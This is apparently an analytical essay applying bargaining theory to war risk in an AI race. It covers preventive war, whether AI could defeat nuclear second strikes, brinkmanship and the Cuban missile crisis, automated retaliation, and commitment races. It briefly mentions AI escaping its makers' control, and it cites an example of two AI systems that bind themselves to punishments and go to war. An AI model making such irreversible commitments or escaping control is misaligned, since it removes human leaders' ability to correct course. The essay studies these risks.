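If B's fast rise is the problem, the two sides could negotiate over its speed instead of over the province. In the earlier example, where future benefits are discounted by 10 percent a year, all the benefits to come are worth 10 today. A war now would destroy a tenth of that and be worth 7.2 to A and 1.8 to B. If B rose over ten years instead of one, A could keep about 7.6 and B would get about 2.4. Both would be better off than if they fought now. B would give up the chance to get strong quickly, but a quick rise would have led to a war that it would probably have lost.

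The case for slowing down is even stronger if AI might escape its makers' control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model of competition between superpowers to show that a moratorium on superintelligence isn't necessarily against a state's self-interest, though the scope for one currently looks limited. But the danger of losing control gives rivals another reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that A's survival is at risk whether or not B keeps control of a superintelligence.

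AI could help negotiators design a slower or more equal rise, perhaps by working out which capabilities both sides should hold back and which they should share. But B would do best if it agreed to take ten years and secretly took one. A would then have given up its chance to fight for nothing in return. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary moratoriums because, without verification, each side would expect the other to carry on in secret and would do the same.

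## First-strike incentives and the survival of nuclear arsenals

A settlement can fail even if the balance of power isn't about to change. If attacking first gives a side a large advantage in the war, each side may be tempted to break a deal it likes, and each knows the other has the same temptation. A war that starts this way is called pre-emptive.

Fearon compares the problem to one faced by two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word because a cheat can expect punishment next time, but that doesn't help here because the victim would be dead.

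### Settlements that would hold

Take the dispute over a province again. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will stick to a settlement that gives it a share x only if x is greater than p_f − c_A. B wins with probability 1 − p_s when it attacks first, so B will stick to the settlement only if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p_s − c_B, which means x is less than p_s + c_B. The settlements that neither side would break are therefore those that satisfy

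p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B.

Fearon calls the set of settlements that both sides prefer to striking first the de facto bargaining range. It is empty if the advantage of going first, p_f − p_s, exceeds the combined costs of war, c_A + c_B.

Suppose A wins a war over the province 80 percent of the time if it attacks first and 30 percent if B does, and war costs each side the equivalent of 0.3 of the province. Both sides would then keep to a settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 of the province. Now suppose that a first strike can destroy most of the victim's weapons, which cuts the attacker's cost to 0.2. A won't keep to a settlement that gives it less than 0.6, and B won't keep to one that gives it less than 0.5. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division of the province would keep both sides from attacking.

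Both sides still prefer some deals to war. If they attacked at the same moment and A had a 55 percent chance of winning, both would rather have any split that gave A between 0.35 and 0.75. Fearon points out that such deals always exist in principle, because the two sides can't both strike first. But if they agree on 0.55 for A, A can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.5 from a surprise attack of its own, compared with 0.45 from the deal. Premise 1 is true here, but a negotiator who tries every possible division of the province will still fail.

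Some advantages for the attacker don't have this effect. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending but doesn't improve the odds of winning, the bargaining range narrows but doesn't close. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely than a stalemate, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had already been at peace while they had the same military technology. Even in the crisis, they started worrying about first strikes quite late, and striking first also had serious political disadvantages. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems worse. In 1914, only a few costly signals of resolve were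 enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war.

Nuclear weapons make the bargaining range much harder to close. The advantage of going first can't be more than 1, so if a war costs each side fifty provinces no matter who starts it, some settlement will hold. The exception is a strike that destroys the rival's ability to retaliate. If such a strike costs the attacker 0.2 when it works and 50 when it fails, and the odds of winning are the same as before, the range closes only if each side's strike is about 99.9 percent certain to work.

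### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a crisis, a leader who doubts that peace will last may consider a much less reliable strike. Suppose country A would lose 50 if country B struck first, and nothing if peace held. If A struck first, it would lose 40, because B would still retaliate with most of its weapons. Striking first is better for A only if the chance that B is about to attack is above 80 percent. If better targeting let A destroy most of B's weapons and so lose only 5 by striking first, the threshold would be 10 percent. Even then, A wouldn't attack if it were sure that B would wait.

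In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied how such fears reinforce each other. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack, even if both sides were rational.

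Fear of being attacked can multiply the risk of an attack, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of risk it sees of the other side attacking makes it half a point more likely to attack. Each side's chance of attacking rises from 5 percent to 7.5, then 8.75, and eventually settles at 10. If each point of perceived risk adds nine tenths of a point instead, the chance settles at 50 percent. Secure arsenals keep the multiplier small, because a frightened leader gains little by striking first.

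Scholars disagree about whether rational leaders would get caught in this spiral. Fearon notes that Powell has argued they wouldn't. Fearon thinks that if both sides prefer peace to striking first, as the householder and the burglar do, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking. Better negotiators could help a lot in that case, provided they backed their reassurances with something the rival could see, such as keeping bombers on the ground.

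Talking would help the gunslingers much less, since each wants to shoot even if he is certain the other won't. Nuclear rivals have the same incentive only if one could destroy the other's retaliatory forces and escape punishment.

### Could AI make retaliation impossible?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that a lead of only months might be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could undermine mutual assured destruction by making nuclear arsenals easier to find and by giving attackers fast autonomous weapons that could disable those arsenals or their command systems.

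Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the question in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, are more sceptical. They describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop any weapons that survive.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might pick out faint traces by combining data from many kinds of sensors. But Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that people worry about, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar data improves detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary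 and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. His conclusion applies to fleets that are survivable today, which may not include every country's.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. He argues that new sensors will do more to help navies protect their own submarines than to help them find an enemy's, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near a navy's own coast than across a distant ocean. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, but Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay closer to home, where ships and aircraft can protect them. Winter-Levy says that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, though never good enough for a disarming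 strike.

AI has better prospects against mobile launchers, the trucks that move Russian and Chinese missiles between hiding places. The United States probably collects more images and intercepts than its analysts can process, and Winter-Levy thinks AI could use them to shrink the search area dramatically. But countermeasures such as decoys and netting over roads are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

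Missile defence would have to stop only the missiles that survived a first strike. Even so, Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors wasted on them. A state facing an effective defence could also look for other ways to deliver its weapons. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

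Cyberattacks on command systems are the hardest part to assess, because outsiders don't know how vulnerable these systems are. An attack might delay retaliation long enough for other attacks to succeed. But nuclear states use several separate networks, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) stresses that the weapons themselves aren't networked. Even cutting a government off from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

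An attacker would have to get almost all of this right on the first attempt, without a realistic test. Suppose it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and that its failures were independent. It would still have about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Fearon doubts that AI could even reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, also considers a decisive advantage unlikely because it would require so many demanding technical conditions to hold.

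Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data is computationally intractable, so no computer could do it well enough. This argument is weaker than the one about testing, because an attacker may need only a good approximation, and a problem that is intractable in its hardest cases can still be manageable in the cases that arise in practice. Winter-Levy is also unsure he would go as far as Geist.

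### Cost and speed

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike impossible. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses a spending race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

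But a factor of ten would bring a $10 million interceptor down only to $1 million, the same as the missile. Getting to $100,000 would take a factor of a hundred. Pimpale's evidence doesn't quite establish the factor of ten, either. At the two rocket companies he looks at, research and administration make up between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of what they are now. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. He expects large savings there, since the price of a specialised component can be many times the price of its materials.

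The speed of technological progress is a more serious problem for the sceptics. Stefanick's forecast of twenty years and Sanchez's of decades assume that technology improves at roughly its usual pace. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast, so that twenty years of progress would take two. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. In the OpenAI scenario, before the last of these submarines was deployed, undersea sensing would already be decades ahead of what planners expected by the end of the class's service.

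Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and faster science doesn't guarantee that a way to find submarines exists. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. They think this depends on whether AI advances faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods when one side's forces are vulnerable. They expect armed forces to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than AI takes to make it, which would give the other side some time to adapt.

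AI probably won't make a leader confident enough to start a war in peacetime, at least while progress is gradual. It could more easily make a first strike less disastrous for the attacker. Strategists disagree about how much that matters. Many academics think that losing a few cities is already unacceptable, so destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons achieves nothing useful. The US government has long tried to limit the damage it would suffer, because it considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty. Both views could be right, since a leader who would never choose to lose two cities in peacetime might do so in a crisis to avoid losing twenty.

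### Fear without a breakthrough

Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and is more worried about mutual fear in an intense crisis. A would attack in peacetime only if it were almost certain that its strike would work. But even a modest fear of attack is enough for B to take precautions, and if B can't see that A doubts its own weapons, those doubts don't reassure B.

Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably might erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. It would also be hard to know whether a rival had such AI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that the first Soviet nuclear test was much easier to detect than an AI breakthrough would be. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors, but might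 not notice if its AI suddenly got much better at analysing the data it already had. They could therefore miss a real danger, or fear one that doesn't exist.

Pimpale expects the fear to affect policy before anyone has built the weapons. States would enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching when their sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Goldstein and Salib also think states would take serious risks to preserve deterrence if AI threatened it. Some of these measures make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely, for example letting lower-ranking officers launch in case an attack cuts them off from the government.

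### What a negotiator could offer

Since no division of the province would hold, the two sides have to negotiate over the advantage of attacking first. In the example where the range was empty, suppose they agree to limit weapons, so that A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 70 percent if A attacks first and rises from 30 to 40 percent if B does. War still reduces an attacker's payoff by 0.2, but the range now runs from 0.5 to 0.6 again.

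In a 1960 essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) saw room for the superpowers to cooperate against surprise attack, since both stood to lose from one. But an agreement to cut arsenals, the most obvious kind, may not be the safest. Schelling explained in *The strategy of conflict* that safety depends on how many missiles would survive an attack. Suppose each attacking missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying one of the rival's. If both sides have 200 missiles, about 40 survive a first strike. If they agree to cut their arsenals to 20, only about 4 survive, and striking first looks more attractive. An AI that could compare thousands of possible limits might help, provided that its users asked how many missiles would survive and not just how many each side would have.

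The limits could cover missile interceptors or surveillance satellites, or keep attack submarines away from the waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting its anti-submarine operations against Chinese missile submarines, even if that somewhat reduced its conventional advantage.

Pimpale objects that a country with a large lead in AI has no reason to sign a treaty that helps only its rival. This objection underestimates what the leader gains from a less frightened rival. Suppose the leader values the ability to disarm its rival as much as one province, and considers nuclear war as bad as losing fifty. It is better off giving up that ability if pursuing it would raise the chance of nuclear war by more than 2 percentage points. If it values the ability as much as ten provinces, the threshold is 20 points, and Pimpale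 is probably right.

Such agreements can also end. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but the United States withdrew in 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, no talks on a successor to New START were under way in September 2026. And a limit on AI that analyses sonar recordings would be much harder to verify than a limit on launchers.

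More warning time would help as well, because a leader who can wait for better information has less need to act on fear. Negotiators could arrange for both sides to keep their fastest-arriving missiles further away, or to announce exercises in advance. Each side could also improve its sensors without an agreement. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI will make early warning more accurate, so that fewer attacks go unnoticed and a first strike is less likely to succeed. But *The strategy of conflict* points out that, for the same money, a system that is less likely to miss a bomber is more likely to mistake a seagull for one.

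The most dependable remedy is an arsenal that can survive an attack, and a state can build one without its rival's consent. It can disperse its launchers, add decoys and further isolate its command systems from outside networks. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected at sea could put them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. None of this requires a negotiator, but a negotiator could give the state time to do it. If A agreed not to deploy new interceptors for ten years, B could replace its vulnerable weapons without having to keep the old ones ready to launch at the first warning.

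## Risking nuclear war without choosing it

Secure arsenals remove most of the reward for striking first, but rivals who have them can still end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. Leaders rarely get to choose between peace and nuclear war. They choose whether to send ships, raise an alert level or leave an ultimatum in place for another day, and each of those choices carries some chance of nuclear war. So even if everyone with power prefers something else to nuclear war, it doesn't follow, as the hopeful argument assumes, that none of them will cause one.

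Suppose a leader in a crisis values getting their way at 0, conceding at −10 and nuclear war at −1,000. If holding out leads to nuclear war with probability r and otherwise succeeds, its expected value is −1,000r, which is better than conceding when r is below 1 percent. So a leader who thinks nuclear war is a hundred times worse than conceding will still run a risk of up to 1 percent to avoid conceding. If ten crises each carry a 1 percent risk, the chance that at least one ends in nuclear war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, even though no leader makes a mistake or prefers war.

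### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat to launch nuclear weapons deliberately is hard to believe when the rival can retaliate and survival isn't at stake. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff can't frighten each other by threatening to jump, because neither would do it. But if the ground is loose and the wind is gusting, a climber who moves closer to the edge might fall. A state can make a believable threat in the same way, by starting something it doesn't fully control, such as a blockade or a limited war. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, describe this strategy, called brinkmanship, as a deliberate and controlled loss of control.

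Powell turned the idea into a model. A state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would run if it were sure that running it would bring victory. If winning is worth w, submitting costs s and disaster costs d, resolve is

R = (w + s) / (w + d).

The leader above has w = 0, s = 10 and d = 1,000, so the leader's resolve is 1 percent. If winning were worth +10 instead of 0, resolve would be about 2 percent.

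A crisis then works like an auction in which the bids are risks. The state willing to bear more risk wins, but both sides bear the risk that builds up until the loser quits. A state that knows it is less resolute won't bid, since it would run a risk and still lose. In this model, crises happen only when the two sides are unsure which of them is more resolute. An AI that showed both sides which one was more resolute could therefore prevent crises, but the less resolute side would lose every dispute and would have good reason to keep the AI from learning how resolute it is.

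States in the model also quit well before they reach their limit, because holding out longer makes victory more likely but never certain. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. If the leader in the ten crises took a risk equal to the same fraction of a 1 percent limit in each crisis, the total risk would be about 1.5 percent instead of 10 percent.

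All of this assumes that events can escape leaders' control. Scholars dispute the likelihood of inadvertent war, in which deliberate steps lead to a war that neither side expected. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, Schelling's strategy depends on a strong possibility of such a war. If leaders never lost control, brinkmanship would be harmless and so wouldn't frighten anyone. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, add that emotions can bring chance into a crisis in ways that a rational cost-benefit calculation doesn't predict. A leader who means to run a 1 percent risk may therefore be running a much larger one.

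### When losing is permanent

If conceding means a permanent loss, valued at −500, the risk a leader would accept rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, as it did for the leader weighing a limited strike. One crisis at 50 percent is about as dangerous as 69 crises at 1 percent each.

This makes the winner-takes-all objection from the LessWrong exchange much stronger, because the losers no longer have to want a nuclear war. They only have to blockade a port or sabotage a data centre, then refuse to stop when the situation gets dangerous, so the war can happen even if Premise 1 is true for everyone involved.

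High stakes for only one side may be less dangerous. Powell expects a small nuclear state whose regime is in danger to be clearly more resolute than the United States, which would then leave it alone. In an AI race, however, the leading side may believe that stopping would hand permanent control to its rival. Both sides would then tolerate enormous risks, and neither could count on the other to back down. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks policymakers already tend to see AI dominance as all or nothing. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but he doubts that leaders would accept a similar disadvantage in AI.

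Better terms for the loser would directly reduce the danger. If the winner can credibly offer the losing leader an outcome that leader values at −50 instead of −500, the risk of nuclear war the leader would tolerate falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. An AI that found such terms would do more for peace than one that helped either side judge threats.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For the first few days President Kennedy's advisers seriously discussed only military attacks, and on 18 October Kennedy was considering a timetable for air strikes that weekend. By 20 October most of the advisers supported a naval blockade, which Kennedy announced on 22 October. Dixit and colleagues see the blockade as brinkmanship. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but Kennedy couldn't fully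 control what happened once the ships were at sea.

A settlement was available early. The Soviet leadership decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, and by 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The Americans didn't know this, and the Soviet leaders had also agreed to look for a better deal. Khrushchev offered to trade the missiles for the no-invasion promise in a private letter on 26 October, but the next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. The US Navy's gentle enforcement of the blockade and a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann proposing the same swap seem to have encouraged him.

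Meanwhile, both leaders were losing control of their forces. General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points towards the Soviet Union without the president's knowledge. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile brought down another over Cuba.

On 27 October, American ships confronted a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the account Dixit and colleagues take from the historian Serhii Plokhy, the submarine had surfaced and was exchanging signals with the Americans when American planes dropped flares to light their photographs. The Soviet captain thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because the signal officer ahead of him had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. So Arkhipov saw the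 American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

The same day, the president's brother Robert privately made an offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The United States would promise not to invade and would remove its missiles from Turkey within months, but the part about Turkey was void if the Soviets mentioned it publicly. Kennedy wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours, and the Air Force was preparing to strike on Monday or Tuesday. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on Sunday morning. He had apparently decided to back down before the offer reached him, so the back channel may have mattered less than people often suppose.

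Estimates of the chance of war varied widely during the crisis. Kennedy put it at 20 percent on the day the blockade began, and later reportedly between one in three and one in two. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the working groups, put it between 0.1 and 1 percent, as did his immediate superiors. They thought American nuclear superiority left any rational Soviet leader no choice but to back down. Ellsberg later learned how far the leaders had been losing control, and concluded that the higher estimates were right.

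Ellsberg's original figure was roughly an estimate of the risk of deliberate war, while Kennedy's covered every way war could start. If both were accurate, at least 95 percent of the risk on the first day of the blockade came from accidents and inadvertent escalation. Both figures were guesses made under great pressure, so the 95 percent figure shouldn't carry much weight. But the disagreement shows how someone can understand both leaders' preferences correctly and still badly underestimate the danger.

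Dixit and colleagues also model the crisis as a thirteen-day game of chicken in which the risk of disaster rises every day and neither side knows how much the other fears war. The cumulative chance of disaster comes out near 60 percent. Kennedy's own estimates helped to set the daily risks, so this result doesn't independently confirm his fears. They also assume that nuclear war is at most ten times as bad as losing the crisis. With those payoffs, even the most frightened leader would run an 18 percent risk to win. They found similar results when they varied the maximum from five to twenty times as bad, but a leader who considered war a hundred times as bad would accept only about a 2 percent risk.

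By the last two days, only very determined types would still be holding out. The modelled risk on the Saturday was close to 50 percent. Settling even two days earlier would have avoided much of the danger.

### False alarms are worse in a crisis

In 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles after mistaking unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Stanislav Petrov didn't believe the report because an attack with only five missiles made little sense and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought that a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

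Both alarms came when nobody was issuing ultimatums. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm once in a thousand days. If a leader thinks the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm should raise it to about 0.1 percent. If a crisis has already raised the daily chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm should raise it to about 50 percent.

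Better bargaining can therefore reduce the risk of accidental war, even though it can't prevent false alarms. If a crisis ends sooner, there is less time in which a false alarm would seem believable. AI might also make false alarms rarer, but Messmer points out that developers have very little data from nuclear crises to train such systems on. The systems may work well in peacetime but misread signals during a crisis.

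### Shorter crises, or more of them

The Cuban crisis is one of the best examples in favor of AI-enhanced bargaining. By 25 October the Soviet leadership would have accepted a deal that Kennedy could also have accepted. A mediator who knew both sides' limits might have ended the crisis before the submarine incident and before the Soviet missile hit the U-2.

Khrushchev raised his demands in his second letter after seeing signs that the Americans might compromise. An AI better at spotting such signs might have found more of them and advised him to hold out longer.

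AI could make each crisis safer, for example by keeping ships apart or warning a leader that a rival has misread an exercise. But leaders may respond by taking more risks. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that the total risk states run in a brinkmanship crisis doesn't depend on how fast the risk rises. If crises become dangerous more slowly, states stay in them longer.

Leaders might also start more crises. If AI cuts the risk that a crisis leads to nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the total risk over ten crises falls from about 10 percent to 5 percent. With twenty crises, it returns to about 10 percent, and with thirty it rises to 14 percent.

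Making the war itself less destructive has a similar effect. A defence that cut the expected damage by 90 percent would raise the resolve of the leader in the first example from 1 percent to 10 percent. Powell finds that American missile defences would probably raise the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States in a crisis with a small nuclear state, unless the defences were almost perfect. The Americans in his model press harder because they expect less damage from an attack, not because they overestimate their defences.

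### Machines that retaliate

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate can automate part of the process. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. (Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.)

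Such a system can deter an attack, because killing the leadership no longer prevents retaliation. It may also reduce the pressure on a leader to launch at the first warning. But if it mistakes something else for an attack, fewer people can intervene as Petrov and Arkhipov did. An automatic threat is also hard to withdraw. Brinkmanship works only if the danger falls quickly once the rival gives in, since otherwise the rival gains nothing by giving in.

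Singer expects no government to let AI models decide on a launch, whatever they do in simulated crises. Politicians, especially authoritarian ones, don't like to give up their most important decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Singer worries more that weapons using AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers needed days to move from favouring an air strike to favouring a blockade.

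Horowitz thinks the choice to automate will depend mainly on how confident states are that their forces would survive a first strike. Confident states have little reason to take risks with automation, so the states most likely to build something like Perimeter are those that already have the most to fear in a crisis.

### Incompatible commitments

AI could also make threats binding in more ordinary disputes. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the ability to commit credibly makes both peaceful agreements and threats more effective. Threats become a problem when two sides bind themselves to demands that can't both be met.

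Suppose A and B are dividing a province worth 100, and each can bind an AI system to demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20. If both demand 60, their systems carry out the threatened punishments and start a nuclear war. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | −1,000, −1,000 |

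If A commits to 60 and B finds out in time, B's best reply is to demand 40. Each side therefore wants to commit first. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how this could go wrong if commitments take time to verify. Both sides may lock in 60 before either sees what the other has done. In this game, committing to 60 blind is worthwhile if the chance that the rival has done the same is below about 1 percent. Both sides could estimate that chance at half a percent, and so both could commit.

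A could try to reduce its risk by demanding 60 *unless* B has already committed to 60. But if B knows that A will back down, B can commit to 60 without risk. A may therefore prefer a commitment with no exceptions. It may even refuse to look at what B has done, so that B gains nothing by committing first.

*The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that intelligence won't necessarily protect the two sides, because the pressure to commit first also pushes them to commit before thinking properly. In its example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely, but they use slightly different definitions of a fair demand. When they meet, each classifies the other as a bully and they go to war. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) took the opposite view, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and partly withdrew it.

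A milder punishment would limit the damage. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a reader imagines two sides that each commit to taking 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 percent, a small loss for an overlap of two points. Nuclear punishments are much harder to scale down like this.

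Binding commitments could also have blocked the 1962 settlement. Kennedy could give up the missiles in Turkey because he could do so secretly and deny that they were part of the deal. If a machine that the Soviets could inspect had bound him to concede nothing, his threat would have been more credible, but he couldn't have made the offer.

### Replacing the worst outcome

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that leaves every player better off with certainty. Here, A and B could agree that if both demand 60, their systems will impose an economic penalty worth −20 to each instead of starting a nuclear war. As long as their demands stay the same, neither can be worse off. They also don't have to agree on what a fair division would be, which they may be unable to do.

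They could do this with layered conditional commitments. Each side's program has a first layer with its demand and original threat, and a second layer that takes effect only if the other program also has one. If the demands then clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and both carry it out if the proposals match. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent, and the clash would trigger a doomsday device. With the second layer, the two still fight for control, but without the device.

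The weak point is the condition that demands stay the same. Once each side loses only 20 in a clash, demanding 60 is worthwhile if the chance that the rival has also done so is below about 14 percent, whereas before it had to be below 1 percent. Suppose each side chooses its demand at random, using odds that leave the other side indifferent between its two options. The chance of a clash then rises from about 0.009 percent to 2 percent, and each side can expect 48.6 instead of 49.9, so a change that was supposed to help both sides leaves both worse off. If one clash in a hundred still became a nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war would be about 0.016 percent, higher than before.

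Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk know about this problem. They expect each side to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other to demand more, but they say that how to define this condition exactly is still an open question. One solution might be to fix the demands before either side knows that a softer penalty will be available, but this would be hard to do if both governments have already read about the idea.

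A commenter on the agenda asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work this out themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that they probably would, but worries that AI systems or the people overseeing them might first make commitments that rule it out.

The order of events matters for nuclear states. Layered commitments need programs that each side can inspect and trust, and Leskelä thinks early AI systems may be bad at credible commitment even if they are superhuman in other ways. A machine like Perimeter will fail to deter an attack if the rival doesn't believe in it, but it will still retaliate.

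## Agreements that AI systems would help to enforce

Binding commitments can make threats worse, but they could also help rival states keep agreements that no court can enforce. The strongest argument for AI-enhanced bargaining is that AI could enforce promises that a rising state can't make credible by itself.

In the province example from the discussion of preventive war, B won't stick to a share of 0.25 because it could get 0.63 a year by fighting once it is stronger. If an enforcer would impose a penalty of more than 0.38 a year on B for breaking the split, B would keep to it and A would have no reason to attack. But B must not control the enforcer, and the penalty must still deter B once it is much stronger.

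### An enforcer that both sides build

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains how rivals might reach such an agreement. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a rising power and the established power it threatens end up at war. According to the post, competition for control of the future may not last long. One actor may use AI to outgrow everyone else. If no one does and the outcome remains uncertain, all sides would gain by having their AI systems negotiate an end to the competition, in which each gives up its military power for the best terms it can get.

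States haven't done this before because a state that disarms can't defend itself against its neighbours. A few have accepted a shared authority, as when the American states handed control of armed force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for enforced cooperation. But the great powers have never trusted a global institution enough to let it hold the weapons it would need to enforce agreements against them.

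The post argues that an AI in control of weapons might earn this trust because it could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely. This would work only if the AI systems could construct the deal and human leaders trusted them.

The main obstacle to constructing the deal is a lack of information. Inspecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) doesn't by itself show how it will behave. If the two sides train a new model together, one of them might sabotage it, and whatever they use to check for sabotage also needs checking. The author replies that the parties need only *enough* verification, and that AI systems, unlike human diplomats, could inspect each other's weights, keep weights in joint custody, or jointly train a successor to enforce the treaty. The author guesses that sufficiently powerful AI could construct such deals,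 but isn't confident.

The amount of verification a state needs depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. If the leader who values the present peace at 0 and domination by a rival at −500 sees no benefit in dominating anyone else, a race with an even chance of being dominated is worth −250. This leader should accept a deal that has up to a 50 percent chance of being a trick. If the leader's country is ahead and has only a 10 percent chance of being dominated, the deal has to be at least 90 percent reliable. The state that is behind may therefore sign a deal on fairly weak evidence, while the state that is ahead holds out for better inspections.

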